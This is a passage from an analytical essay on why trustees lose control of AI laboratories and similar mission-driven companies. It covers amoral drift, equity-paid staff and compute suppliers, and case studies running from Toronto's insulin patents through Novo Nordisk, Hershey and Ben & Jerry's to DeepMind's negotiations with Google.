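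The reverse takeover doesn't happen, because a conscientious buyer would have to pay $150 for the polluting company and would then earn only $100 from it. Hart and Zingales call this one-way movement "amoral drift". It depends partly on their assumption that a buyer gets no lasting satisfaction from having prevented harm, which may not be true of every rich philanthropist.

Hart and Zingales acknowledge limits to their argument. American courts have made it difficult to threaten shareholders with a much lower second price, and the defences that many companies have adopted in effect force a bidder to hold a vote. Hart and Zingales think some drift persists because directors mistakenly believe that the law obliges them to maximise the share price. A bidder also cannot buy control that is not for sale, and they list ownership by a foundation, such as the one behind the brewer Carlsberg, among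 the ways a founder can protect a company's purpose.

A laboratory under trustees is thus fairly safe from a hostile bid, but funding rounds can still cause a milder drift in its ownership. An investor who expects the trustees' veto to disappear will pay more for shares than one who hopes it will survive. Over several rounds, the shareholders who would accept lower profits sell out or are diluted, and the trustees face owners with less and less sympathy for them.

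### Staff and suppliers as further investors

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter published in the Harvard Law Review in 2025, applied the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic. It concluded that both had protected their boards from shareholders but not from the employees and computing suppliers they paid partly in equity, whom it calls "superstakeholders". These groups want profit as much as any shareholder does, and they can also cripple the organisation by withdrawing their labour or computing power.

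Start-ups pay staff in shares because they are short of cash, banks are wary of lending to them, and skilled people can demand high pay. An engineer who could earn $1 million a year elsewhere, but accepts $400,000 plus shares she expects to be worth $600,000, is in effect investing $600,000 a year. A veto that lowers the value of the shares costs her money, just as it costs a venture capital fund. In the invented project above, if staff forgo 3 in salary for shares, the project needs 13, counting that contribution, and its employees, like its investors, will ask what the trustees might stop.

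In February 2024 OpenAI employees could sell shares to the investment firm Thrive Capital at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. A holding worth $1 million at the earlier price had become worth about $2.8 million. Gains of this size give employees a strong financial motive, but they don't prove that the motive decides what employees do. The chapter's account of why OpenAI's staff threatened to resign in November 2023 is explicitly speculative, and loyalty to the chief executive could also explain the threat.

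Suppliers of computing power can also be investors in the organisations they supply. According to the chapter, observers believe that a substantial part of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI consisted of credits for Microsoft's cloud service, which made it an investor and a supplier in the same transaction. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

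A supplier paid in cash has somewhat different interests. As the chapter notes, suppliers who are owed money prefer a stable customer to a reckless one, so they might welcome trustees who prevent a disaster. But a long-term contract makes caution more expensive. If a laboratory has promised to pay 5 a year for six years and its trustees delay a product for one of those years, it loses that year's income from the product and still owes the 5. The contract works like a loan, because the laboratory must keep earning to meet the payments, and the supplier may be able to renegotiate the terms if the laboratory falls behind.

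Trustees could resist this pressure more easily with money from people who accept lower returns, but such money is scarce. Ordinary savers with a conscience, the kind of shareholder Hart and Zingales had in mind, mostly can't buy shares in an unlisted start-up. According to the chapter, such a company has to rely on wealthy individuals and institutions, and only some of them are able and willing to put purpose ahead of profit.

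### Objections

When demand for shares is strong, investors don't always insist on control. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of 'self-appointed mission guardians'* (2026) reports an argument by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School that investors in both companies supply capital without having the final say over how management balances commercial aims against others. In the invented project, investors who expected to recover 14 with the trustees' veto and 19 without it would provide the 10 in either case, so the trustees would have to give up some of the profits but none of their power.

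Studies of start-up finance also show a mixed pattern. The economist Giacinta Cestone cites evidence that venture capitalists usually get substantial control rights along with their shares. By contrast, she notes, large companies that invest in start-ups and drug companies that back biotechnology firms often take most of the equity.

Investor demand can fall, and a laboratory that raised money easily one year may struggle to raise it the next. Investors may also accept a trustee veto because they don't expect anyone to use it. In that case, their indifference shows that the trustees are weak, even if the terms look generous to the trustees. The rest of the contract can help show whether investors take the veto seriously. If they do, they should pay less for their shares or ask for protection, such as a right to get their money back if the structure doesn't change.

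*When revenue replaces capital.* A laboratory with a profitable product needs fewer investors. Hwang and Lund (2025), summarising their research for the University of Oxford's law faculty, describe nonprofit enterprises that have enjoyed "prolonged economic success" without shareholders to discipline them. One of their examples, the American Automobile Association, says it serves more than 59 million members. If the invented laboratory could earn 10 of the 40 it needs for its second system, investors would have to supply only 30, the amount they expect to recover when the trustees keep full power to stop the laboratory's work.

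Revenue has two drawbacks as a source of independence. It usually comes after the years in which a laboratory most needs outside money, and by then the trustees may already have conceded a good deal. It also comes from releasing products, so trustees who stop a release cut their own budget. Still, thousands of small customers find it much harder to make demands together than one investor or supplier does alone, and on Pfeffer and Salancik's account that makes them safer to depend on.

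*When founders want control.* A founder who finds the trustees inconvenient may present a change as a condition of new investment when investors would have settled for less. The need for money is a respectable argument, and trustees who can't see the negotiations can't easily check it. The entrepreneur in Aghion and Bolton's model also cares about more than money, and a real founder may care about running the company without interference. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic as having both public-spirited and financial motives, which makes it hard to tell from their statements what they wanted.

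### What the rival explanations predict

Dependence on capital is one of several possible reasons why trustees lose power. The main others are founders' ambition, competition and weak boards. Each leads to different expectations about when trustees will lose power and who will gain it.

| Explanation | When trustees lose power | Who gains it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for capital | Around funding rounds and large supply contracts | Investors, suppliers and staff with shares | Trustees lose power when money is plentiful, or raise huge sums without conceding anything |
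| Founders' ambition | Whenever the trustees get in the founder's way | The founder or chief executive | The founder accepts limits that no funder or regulator asked for |
| Competition | When a rival gets ahead | Nobody in particular; trustees keep their rights but stop using them | Laboratories under the same rivalry behave very differently |
| Weak boards | When trustees first try to use a power | Whoever is better informed and organised | A united, expert and well-prepared board loses anyway |

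Competition is the hardest of these to separate from capital, because a rival's spending raises the amount that everyone else must find. A laboratory with a rich parent company can help to distinguish the two. If capital is the problem, secure funding should protect its trustees from outside investors, although the parent may want control. The trustees should feel the same pressure to release products, however much money they have, if the problem is competition.

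In Hart and Zingales's model, however, fiercer competition can reduce the profit that a company gives up by behaving well. Suppose a company can make ten units, at a cost of 6 each with a dirty technology or 8 each with a clean one. At a price of 10, it earns 40 from dirty production and 20 from clean, so choosing the clean technology means giving up 20. If competition pushes the price down to 7, clean production loses money, and the company can either earn 10 by polluting or close. Avoiding pollution now means giving up only 10, but it also means closing down, and Hart and Zingales acknowledge that managers and workers may care more about survival than about anything else. They also leave open whether it is acceptable to do harm that a rival would otherwise do, which is close to the reason Altman gave in 2015 for building AI at all.

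To tell whether the need for capital or a founder's ambition weakened the trustees, one can compare what investors asked for with what the trustees gave up. If the trustees gave up more than investors asked for, and the extra power went to the chief executive, ambition is the better explanation. A founder who mainly wants money for the project should also be willing to give investors votes, whereas one who wants control will resist both investors and trustees, perhaps by using super-voting shares.

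The law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026) makes the general point that legal form gives directors more freedom to choose but "never guarantees the choice". Comparing organisations that needed similar sums can help show whether a board lost power because of its own weakness or because of its need for money. If a board that had prepared its case and lined up other funders kept its power where an unprepared one lost it, the money alone can't explain the difference. But dependence can also weaken a board. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests that OpenAI's nonprofit board was too remote from the staff and from Microsoft to foresee how they would react in 2023. Better information might have changed the board's timing or tactics, but the laboratory would still have needed the same people and servers.

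Several of these explanations can apply to the same case. A founder may choose a compliant board, and a rival's progress may then create a need for money that the board is too weak to question. Judging how much the money mattered requires asking whether the trustees would have kept their power if the same sum had come without conditions.

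## What older foundations and trusts show

If the need for money is what weakens trustees, they should last longest where the business pays its own way. Older foundations and trusts allow a rough test of this, because some of them controlled companies that rarely asked investors for anything. Their histories also show that trustee control can end in three ways:

- Outsiders take it, by means of money, the law or force.
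- The trustees sell it, usually because they think the proceeds will serve their purpose better than the power does.
- An acquirer promises to respect the trustees' authority and later ignores the promise.

The capital theory is mainly about outsiders. It explains little about cases where trustees sell a company that needs no money, or where an owner overrides a board years after buying the business.

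| Case | Who held control | Need for outside resources | What happened to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin patents | A university | High for about a year, then low | Lasted until the patents expired |
| Novo Nordisk | A Danish foundation | Low | Still in place |
| Carl Zeiss | A German foundation | Moderate, met by listing subsidiaries | Lost in East Germany in 1948, still in place in the West |
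| Hershey | A school's trust | Low | The trustees tried to sell, and a court stopped them |
| Wellcome | A medical charity | Low | The trustees sold |
| Blue Cross of California | A nonprofit insurer | Moderate | The directors gave it up, and charities received the value |
| Ben & Jerry's | An independent board inside a subsidiary | Low after the sale of 2000 | The owner overrode the board |

Seven contrasting cases are not a sample, so they can show that something happens but not how often.

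### The University of Toronto's insulin patents

In January 1922 Leonard Thompson, a young diabetic close to death, recovered after doctors in Toronto injected him with an extract of cattle pancreas. That April the extract's discoverers asked the University of Toronto to hold a patent on it solely to stop anyone else from patenting it. They wrote that once they had published the method, "no one could secure a profitable monopoly". The University of Toronto's *The Manufacture of Insulin* includes the letter and records that three of the discoverers assigned the patent to the university's governors in January 1923 for one dollar. Like Altman's plan of June 2015, this arrangement gave trustees control of a technology and not just a company.

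By May 1922 the university's own Connaught Laboratories had reached the limit of their capacity and could not make enough insulin. According to a history by the University of Toronto, the American drug company Eli Lilly had offered help three times since December, but John Macleod, who headed the department where insulin was discovered, hesitated to work with a commercial firm.

On 30 May Lilly signed a one-year exclusive licence for the United States. *Patenting in the public interest* (Cassier and Sinding, 2008) recounts that Lilly had to share any improvement in the method and hand over any patents on it, except in the United States.

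Toronto nearly lost its control through that exception. In September 1922 Lilly applied for an American patent on a better way of purifying insulin, without telling the university. The university's patent adviser, Charles Riches, warned in April 1923 that Lilly's claims covered the product as well as the process, so the company could gain an American monopoly whatever method its rivals used. Toronto asked Lilly to narrow the application. When that failed, Toronto backed a competing application by a researcher in St Louis who had developed a similar principle.

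Lilly then gave way and handed its patent to the university. It also proposed that all future licensees put their patents into a common pool, which would stop any of them from doing to Lilly what Lilly had tried to do to Toronto. Cassier and Sinding think the company probably did not want to lose its scientific cooperation with the university or fight the discoverers of a life-saving drug in court. Toronto also had some bargaining power because its basic patent was very broad, Lilly's exclusive rights were about to lapse, and the Connaught Laboratories knew what insulin cost to make. The university refused Lilly's request to keep its exclusive rights until January 1924.

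The university then licensed several companies. It judged their scientific staff, inspected their factories, tested their batches and approved their advertising. It could refer a price it thought too high to a panel of three auditors. It also charged a 5 percent royalty. Britain's Medical Research Council, to which Toronto had given its British patent rights, criticised the royalty because patients would bear the cost. Toronto replied that it tested the companies' insulin free of charge.

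The quarrel with Lilly supports the capital theory, since the University of Toronto came closest to losing control when it depended on one partner for work it could not do itself. But that dependence lasted only about a year. Once Lilly had worked out how to make insulin in bulk, other companies could do it too, and Toronto could choose among them. AI developers have so far needed more outside resources with each generation of systems. If Toronto had been in that position, it would have had to negotiate with Lilly repeatedly.

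Toronto's authority also had an end date, because patents expire. A 1941 law required the US Food and Drug Administration to test and certify every batch of insulin. The next year Lilly began sending its samples only to the agency, saying that the university's basic patents had lapsed. By then a public regulator was in place to take over the work. Greg Brockman tentatively planned a similar handover for OpenAI in 2017, but without a date.

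### Danish foundation-owned companies

August Krogh, a Danish physiologist, returned from Toronto in 1922 with permission to make insulin. The business he helped found is now part of Novo Nordisk, which a foundation controls. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) reports that such foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest corporations.

A founder who gives his shares in a company to a foundation typically does so at the end of his career, and Danish law does not let him take them back. The foundation's directors then mostly choose their own successors. Directors receive a fixed fee, on average a little more than $13,000 a year, and no shares or options.

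A state regulator supervises these foundations lightly. They must submit audited accounts that disclose any transaction involving a conflict of interest, and the regulator checks that they follow the law and their charters. It can replace directors for gross violations but not for managing the company badly, and private parties generally have no standing to sue. Hansmann and Thomsen knew of only one recent case of such misconduct, in which someone created a foundation to escape creditors.

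Earlier Danish studies found that foundation-owned companies were about as profitable as others, with steadier earnings, although standard theory predicts poor results when directors have so little to gain or fear. Sasin's *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, a business school's account of a talk by Thomsen, describes newer research on 318 listed firms between 2000 and 2020. That research found that foundation-owned companies were more profitable than family-owned and investor-owned ones of similar size in the same industry.

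Hansmann and Thomsen list several reasons for caution when comparing foundation-owned companies with investor-owned ones. Foreign buyers often acquire the most profitable Danish companies and take them off the stock exchange, but foundations generally refuse to sell. The best investor-owned companies therefore drop out of the comparison, while the best foundation-owned ones stay in. Small foundation-owned companies also tend to do worse than their peers, and large ones better.

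The charters matter most for a comparison with AI. The Hempel Foundation's charter, which Hansmann and Thomsen call typical, puts the continuation and development of the company first and supports charity with what is left. Directors with that purpose want much the same things as a patient investor. So the Danish record shows that people without a stake can run a business well, but it offers little evidence on whether they would keep to a purpose that costs the business money.

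### Survival and survivorship bias

*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compares 394 foundation-owned companies with about 50,000 others, using data from 2003 to 2012 and leaving out financial firms. It estimates that 30 percent of foundation-owned companies survive beyond the age of 40, against 10 percent of the others.

Part of that gap arises because founders usually give foundations an existing business, often one that has done well for decades, so companies that failed young never had the chance to become foundation-owned. This survivorship bias can be large. Suppose that of every 1,000 new companies, 333 reach the age of 20 and 100, or 10 percent, reach 40. Suppose too that foundations receive only companies that are already 20 years old and do nothing to help them last. About 30 percent of those companies (100 in 333) will still reach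 40. These invented figures reproduce the whole gap without any benefit from foundation ownership.

Thomsen and colleagues also looked at which companies closed or merged out of existence during the study. This happened to 1.5 percent of the foundation-owned companies and 2.8 percent of the others. A difference remained after they adjusted for size and profitability, but it disappeared when they compared foundation-owned companies only with family-owned ones. This suggests that foundations are steadier owners than most, but that their companies are not clearly more durable than those owned by families.

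We can learn even less from the studies about how often trustees lose control. Hansmann and Thomsen included only foundations with more than half of the votes, so their data exclude any foundation that had sold its stake or lost its majority before 2003. Of the 110 foundations they followed, one gave up its stake in the next five years.

### Growth from retained earnings

Neither study measured how much of these companies' growth was funded by profits they kept and reinvested, but the companies' finances suggest that a great deal was. In Hansmann and Thomsen's sample, foundations owned all the shares of 58 percent of the companies, so those companies had no outside shareholders to supply equity. Only 13 percent were listed on a stock exchange. Thomsen and colleagues found that equity funded 52 percent of the assets of foundation-owned companies, against 42 percent for other companies, so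 they also relied less on borrowing. The same paper describes foundation-owned companies as reliant on self-financing and unwilling to dilute the foundation's ownership.

That caution may hold them back. *Performance Drivers in Foundation Owned Firms II* (2023) notes that a company which cannot raise money on public stock markets may grow more slowly. A shortage of capital can also make a company look more profitable even though it creates less value. Suppose a company has two projects that cost 100 each. One earns 20 a year and the other 12, and capital costs 8 percent. If it can fund only the better project, it earns a return of 20 percent and has 12 left after the cost of capital. If it can fund both, its return falls to 16 percent but it has 16 left.

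A brewer or a hearing-aid maker can accept slower growth more easily than an AI laboratory can. Danish founders mostly built a profitable company before appointing trustees, whereas OpenAI appointed its trustees before it had anything to sell.

Outside money did not always weaken the foundations. In Hansmann and Thomsen's sample, returns were highest where the foundation held between half and three quarters of the equity and outsiders held the rest. This may be because profitable companies attract investors more easily. Even so, the foundations in this group had sold a good part of the cash-flow rights and still had a majority of the votes.

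### Distance between foundation and management

Hansmann and Thomsen mainly wanted to know why some foundations supervise better than others. They scored each foundation on six features, such as having its own office, owning more than one company, and having a board largely separate from the company's. An earlier version of their paper, *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, called the common factor "managerial distance".

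Return on assets averaged 5 percent and was about 1.1 percentage points higher for each additional point on the score. Companies with at most two directors on the foundation's board earned 6.4 percent, compared with 3.8 percent for those with more. Returns were highest when the two boards shared a few members rather than none, up to a quarter of the foundation's board, which usually meant one or two people.

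This fits Aghion and Tirole's argument that a superior needs information to have real authority. Foundation directors who all sit on the company's board have to supervise themselves, and those with no link to the company may not know enough to object.

The evidence for cause and effect is suggestive at best, partly because a profitable company can more easily afford a separate office or outside directors. When Hansmann and Thomsen looked only at changes within each company, the link between governance and performance disappeared, although governance changed so little in five years that this test could have missed an effect. Better evidence is that governance scores from 1998 predicted returns from 2003 to 2008, while profits in 1998 did not lead to higher scores later.

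A harsher example comes from Denmark, where a 1988 law let savings banks become listed companies controlled by foundations. The law required more than half of each foundation's directors to sit on the bank's board too. Of the 17 banks that converted, only six survived to 2009. Some failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, partly because the foundations had monitored them badly. These foundations had kept their votes and sold only a minority of the shares, so weak boards explain the failures better than investors' demands do. Parliament dropped the overlap requirement in 2011.

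### Novo Nordisk in 2025

The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28 percent of Novo Nordisk's capital but about 77 percent of the votes, because the company has two classes of shares. Of every 100 shares, roughly 24 are A shares with ten votes each, and the foundation's holding company owns all of them. The other 76 are B shares with one vote each, and the holding company owns about four of those. Its 28 shares therefore carry 244 of the 316 votes.

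In 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation used its voting majority in Novo Nordisk to change the company's board. Novo Nordisk had lost ground to Eli Lilly in the market for weight-loss drugs, its share price had fallen by more than half from its 2024 peak, and it had replaced its chief executive. The board proposed adding a few directors with new skills while keeping some continuity, but the foundation wanted a much larger change. Pharmaceutical Executive (2025) quotes the outgoing board's explanation that, given the foundation's majority, it thought it best to call a shareholders' meeting to elect new directors.

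On 14 November, seven Novo Nordisk directors stepped down, including the chair and vice chair (Novo Nordisk, 2025). The five who remained (Fortune, 2025) were Kasim Kutay, who runs the foundation's holding company, and four directors elected by employees. Shareholders elected Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair and a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk, to lead the new board.

The foundation therefore had real as well as formal authority, and the board conceded before anyone had voted. Owners of 72 percent of the capital could not stop the foundation. They could sell their shares, but the company was not relying on them to buy new ones, since its profits paid for its growth. The foundation's chair also knew the business and had already been attending board meetings as an observer.

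The test was easy in one respect, because the foundation and most investors both wanted the company to compete better. The change also increased the overlap between the two boards. Novo Holdings said Sørensen would serve for a limited period and step down as chair of the holding company, which suggests the foundation saw the drawback of so much overlap.

The Carl Zeiss Foundation in Germany has lasted even longer. The physicist Ernst Abbe created it in 1889 and soon made it the owner of the Zeiss optical works in Jena. In 1948 the authorities in the Soviet zone expropriated the works, ending the foundation's control there. Better finances would not have prevented that. The foundation continued in West Germany, where managers and scientists from Jena had restarted the business. Until 2004 the business was legally part of the foundation, so it could not sell shares of its own. The foundation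 now owns all of Carl Zeiss AG, and investors can buy shares only in subsidiaries such as the medical technology company Carl Zeiss Meditec.

### Hershey and the trustees who wanted to sell

Milton Hershey, the chocolate maker, left his company to a trust that funds a school for children from poor families. In 2002 the trust held 77 percent of the votes and 31 percent of the common shares, according to Convenience Store News' *Hershey Trust Halts Sale*. Neither the trust nor the company was short of money, but the trustees worried that too much of the school's wealth depended on one business. In July they announced a plan to sell their controlling stake and spread the money over other investments.

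Hershey's share price jumped 25 percent, from $62.50 to $78.30. The chewing gum maker Wrigley offered about $12 billion for the company, and Nestlé and Cadbury Schweppes jointly offered about $10.2 billion. But residents of Hershey's home town, where some 6,200 people worked for the company, were furious. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked the local court that oversees charitable trusts to block any sale. PRovoke Media's *A Failure of PR Planning Lays Hershey Trust Low* reported that a meeting with Fisher's own office had apparently prompted the trustees to seek a sale.

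According to a law article by Komoroski, the court granted a temporary injunction and a higher court upheld it. On 17 September the trustees voted 10 to 7 to keep the company. Their spokesman, Robert Vowler, gave mainly financial reasons in Lawrence Journal-World's *Hershey trust decides sale not so sweet*. He said Wrigley's offer was partly in its own shares, so it would not have diversified the trust's assets, and the all-cash offer from Nestlé and Cadbury was too low. He also admitted that the trustees had to be "very mindful" of the injunction. The judge later ordered the trust to give the attorney general prompt written notice of any future plan to sell, according to Convenience Store News' *Judge Blasts Hershey Trust Board*.

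It is debatable whether Fisher protected the trust's purpose. The share price fell back to $65.00, and in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, Klick and Sitkoff (2008) treated the episode as evidence that control by a charitable trust is costly. Hansmann and Thomsen replied that a single event at a single company proves little. They pointed out that Hershey's shares did much better than both its industry and the wider market over the four years around the event.

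Both points can be true, because a takeover bid normally raises the share price to include a premium for control, and a company can do well for years without being worth as much as a bidder would pay. But the trust existed for the school, and Fisher objected on behalf of the town. The official who enforces a trust may defend people its founder did not name, especially if those people are voters.

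The trust also blocked a tie-up between Hershey and Cadbury in 2007 and stopped Hershey from bidding for Cadbury in 2010, according to Fortune (2016).

The Wellcome Trust sold its drug company, and nobody stopped the sale. Henry Wellcome had left the British company to trustees on his death in 1936, to pay for medical research. They sold shares to the public in 1986 and 1992, and in 1995 they agreed to sell their remaining stake, about 40 percent of the company, to its rival Glaxo. The company was profitable, but much of its profit came from a few drugs, and the trustees wanted an income for research that didn't depend on those drugs. The trust is now one of the world's largest funders of medical research.

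Blue Cross of California was a nonprofit health insurer that competed with companies that could sell shares. In 1993 it moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and sold about a fifth of WellPoint to investors. Blue Cross argued at first that it owed charity nothing because it was still a nonprofit. State regulators and consumer groups disagreed, and in 1996 two new health foundations received cash and shares worth about $3 billion. Officials later had to consider a similar question when OpenAI restructured.

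The need for capital explains part of the Blue Cross case, but little of what happened at Hershey or Wellcome. The Hershey trustees had a duty to a school and the Wellcome trustees to medical research, and money could serve either purpose as well as a company could. But a trust whose purpose is to keep a technology safe can't buy back the right to stop a dangerous product, even if it spends the proceeds of a sale on safety research. If its duty is loosely worded, its trustees may still persuade themselves that the money would do more good.

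### Ben & Jerry's after the sale

Ben & Jerry's, the Vermont ice cream maker known for its political campaigns, first sold shares to the public in 1984 to pay for a factory. The sale left it open to a takeover, and in 2000 the consumer goods company Unilever bought it for $326 million. The founders insisted on an independent board with authority to protect the brand and its reputation, according to the company's account of the merger agreement in Fortune (2022).

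The board had a purpose and some contractual rights, including the right to sue to enforce the agreement, but it did not have final control because Unilever owned the shares.

For two decades this mattered little. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank because sales there conflicted with its values. Unilever responded in 2022 by selling the Israeli business and the local trademark rights to a businessman who would continue those sales. Ben & Jerry's sued, they settled that December, and the new owner kept the business. In 2024 Ben & Jerry's sued again, accusing Unilever of silencing its social activism.

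Ben & Jerry's board lost its independent members soon after Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. Magnum introduced a nine-year term limit that counted past service, which ended the terms of chair Anuradha Mittal and two other directors. It told three more to complete training and sign what the board called an "allegiance pledge" or face removal, according to Insurance Journal's *Ben & Jerry’s Board Says More Directors Face Removal* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that six of the eight directors had gone by late January 2026. Only the chief executive and a director appointed by Unilever remained.

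Magnum defends its actions by accusing Mittal of "serious misconduct". It says an audit of the charitable foundation funded by Ben & Jerry's raised concerns about conflicts of interest. VCPost's *Ben & Jerry's Board Reduced to Two Directors After Magnum's Misconduct Allegations* (2026) also reports Magnum's claim that the other independent directors had not agreed to compliance training. Mittal sued Unilever for defamation in March 2026. Ben & Jerry's alleges that Magnum investigated Mittal in bad faith, blocked charitable funds and changed the bylaws so that the board could meet without any independent directors, according to ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry's legal battle* (2026). Marrow reported for Reuters that the removed directors have also challenged Magnum's plan to appoint new ones.

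On 21 August 2026 a federal judge dismissed major parts of Ben & Jerry's suit against Unilever (Claims Journal, 2026, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*). Ben Cohen, one of the founders of Ben & Jerry's, said afterwards that the issue was whether the company would "continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with" (quoted in Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*).

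Whoever is right about Mittal, Magnum emptied the board by changing the rules on who could serve, without cancelling the merger agreement. A contract that guarantees an independent board gives limited protection if the owner can write those rules and the directors can respond only by suing, which takes years.

Ben & Jerry's sold shares early on to build a factory, which made it a possible takeover target. But the need for capital doesn't explain the events of 2025, when the company wasn't asking investors for anything. The board lost because the company's owner had come to see the board's decisions as costly, and because the board had no votes to resist with. Magnum had also inherited the promise of 2000 from Unilever, so it had never needed to make that promise to win the founders' consent.

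## DeepMind's attempts to secure independence from Google

DeepMind's founders spent about seven years trying to put their most powerful technology beyond Google's sole control, while Google owned the company and paid for its research. They relied on promises from a buyer, as the founders of Ben & Jerry's had. But unlike Ben & Jerry's, which had its own customers, DeepMind came to sell its research almost entirely to Google.

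Public filings record who owned and directed DeepMind and what it cost. The ethics agreement and the later negotiations are secret, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from people who spoke to journalists anonymously.

### The sale of January 2014

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating a sale to Google that would give the founders money and computers but let them keep control. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 investigation for The Economist's magazine 1843, puts the price at $600 million.

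The founders were in a strong position to make demands. DeepMind (2014) reported a loss of £6.56 million for 2013 and £32 million in cash at the end of the year, enough for almost five more years at that rate. Hassabis also had a plan to pay for research by designing games. Facebook was interested in buying the company, and Musk says in his complaint against OpenAI that he and Luke Nosek, a DeepMind director, tried to raise the money to buy it themselves.

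The founders used this position to insist on an ethics board, as Lin and Selinger noted in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* (2014). Hassabis told the journalist Steven Levy in 2015 that Google had also agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes. Months after the sale, 9to5Google's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* still described the board as a work in progress.

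According to Hodson, the two companies had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale. It put DeepMind's core AGI technology, "whenever it may be created", under a panel called the Ethics Board and prevented Google from unilaterally taking over DeepMind's intellectual property. This account rests on one unnamed person familiar with the deal, who thought the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing. Another unnamed source said all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement, and neither company has published the text.

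The official register at Companies House suggests that DeepMind's position was weaker. On 24 January 2014 all three founders left DeepMind's board, along with Nosek and the other outside directors. Their replacements were a solicitor and two people with addresses at Google's offices in California and Dublin. Hassabis still ran the business, but Google now chose the directors. DeepMind's accounts for 2014 list Google Ireland Holdings as its sole owner.

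It matters who the parties to the contract were, because somebody has to enforce it. If they were DeepMind and Google, directors appointed by Google were entitled to decide whether DeepMind should sue Google. The founders would have needed rights in their own names to enforce it themselves, and Hodson doesn't report whether they had any. The Ethics Board's authority also depended on DeepMind having created AGI, and the two sides could easily disagree about whether it had.

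Even on a favourable reading, this was not trustee control in the strict sense. The founders had a financial stake, because part of their payment for the company depended on their staying for some years. Hodson estimates that Hassabis's stock was worth about £100 million. Their panel would control only one future technology, while Google could appoint DeepMind's directors and set its budget from the first day.

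### The meeting at SpaceX and the creation of Alphabet

An oversight council for DeepMind met in 2015 at the headquarters of Musk's company SpaceX and did not meet again. According to Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023), attendees included Hassabis, Larry Page and Eric Schmidt of Google, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. Sam Teller, then Musk's chief of staff, told Isaacson that Musk left thinking the council was a sham.

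Musk's disappointment may be part of the reason, but there was also a conflict of interest. By December both Musk and Hoffman were backing OpenAI, which Musk had helped to found partly as a counterweight to Google, so DeepMind could hardly brief them on its unpublished research. It is unclear whether this group was the Ethics Board of Hodson's agreement or a separate advisory body. Either way, the people who knew enough to oversee DeepMind also tended to have money in the field, and membership of the group didn't stop them from funding a competitor.

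In August 2015 Google announced that it would become one of several companies under a new parent, Alphabet. This gave DeepMind's founders a way to seek distance from Google without leaving the group. Alphabet later reported DeepMind among its "Other Bets", separately from Google, until 2023. DeepMind's legal position changed less, and its 2017 accounts still list Google as an intermediate parent and the source of its financial support.

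### Project Mario

The founders wanted more than an internal reorganisation, and the talks about a new structure were code-named Project Mario. One reported proposal was a nine-member board, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. Neither company has published the terms, so these details are much less certain than the figures in DeepMind's accounts.

Five votes would be a majority on such a board. If each company's members voted together, either side would need two of the three independents, so it would matter a good deal who appointed them. The board would also need protection from DeepMind's parent company. Under the UK's Companies Act 2006, shareholders with a majority of the votes can remove a director at any time, whatever the company has agreed with that director. As the only shareholder, the parent company could have dismissed both the independents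 and the DeepMind members, unless the parties changed the voting rights attached to the shares.

The founders' later proposals would have dealt with this problem. Langley and Coulter (2021), in *Inside DeepMind's secret plot to break away from Google*, reported from unnamed sources that DeepMind's leaders told staff in 2017 of a plan to become a "global interest company", a term with no legal meaning. In later talks they sought to make DeepMind a company limited by guarantee, a British form that has members instead of shareholders and is often used by charities. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), which reproduces part of a Wall Street Journal report, also refers to a structure used by nonprofits. According to the Journal's unnamed sources, the founders reasoned that no single corporation should control such powerful AI.

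DeepMind would have had no shares, so no owner could have used them to dismiss the board. But Alphabet would have had to give up the company that Google had bought. In the version that Langley and Coulter describe, Alphabet would have kept funding DeepMind and received an exclusive licence to its technology, provided that Alphabet did not use it for weapons or surveillance. DeepMind would have been formally independent but reliant on Alphabet for all its income. Unless Alphabet committed the money for many years, it could have put pressure on the new board whenever the budget came up for renewal.

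While the talks continued, Google absorbed DeepMind Health, which was building an app that warned hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse. Suleyman had set up a panel of independent reviewers for the unit and had promised in 2016 that DeepMind would never link patient data with Google accounts, products or services. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the unit would join a new division, Google Health. Hodson found that partner hospitals had received three days' notice. DeepMind replied that no contracts had yet moved to Google and that none would without the hospitals' consent.

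The health panel had no influence over who owned the unit, so it couldn't have stopped the move. One member, Mike Bracken, had quit in December 2017 because he thought the panel was more window-dressing than real oversight, according to several people who spoke to Hodson. He had asked for powers like those of non-executive directors, and Suleyman reportedly scoffed. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, defended it by saying that members could speak openly, which company directors often can't. That gave them some influence over DeepMind's reputation.

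DeepMind's *Report and Financial Statements* for 2018 records that DeepMind announced another transfer in the same month, a distribution of intellectual property to a company in the Google group. The agreement made before the sale barred Google only from acting unilaterally, so this doesn't show that Google broke it. DeepMind may have consented, although Google had appointed the directors who would formally have given that consent.

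### What DeepMind cost and who paid

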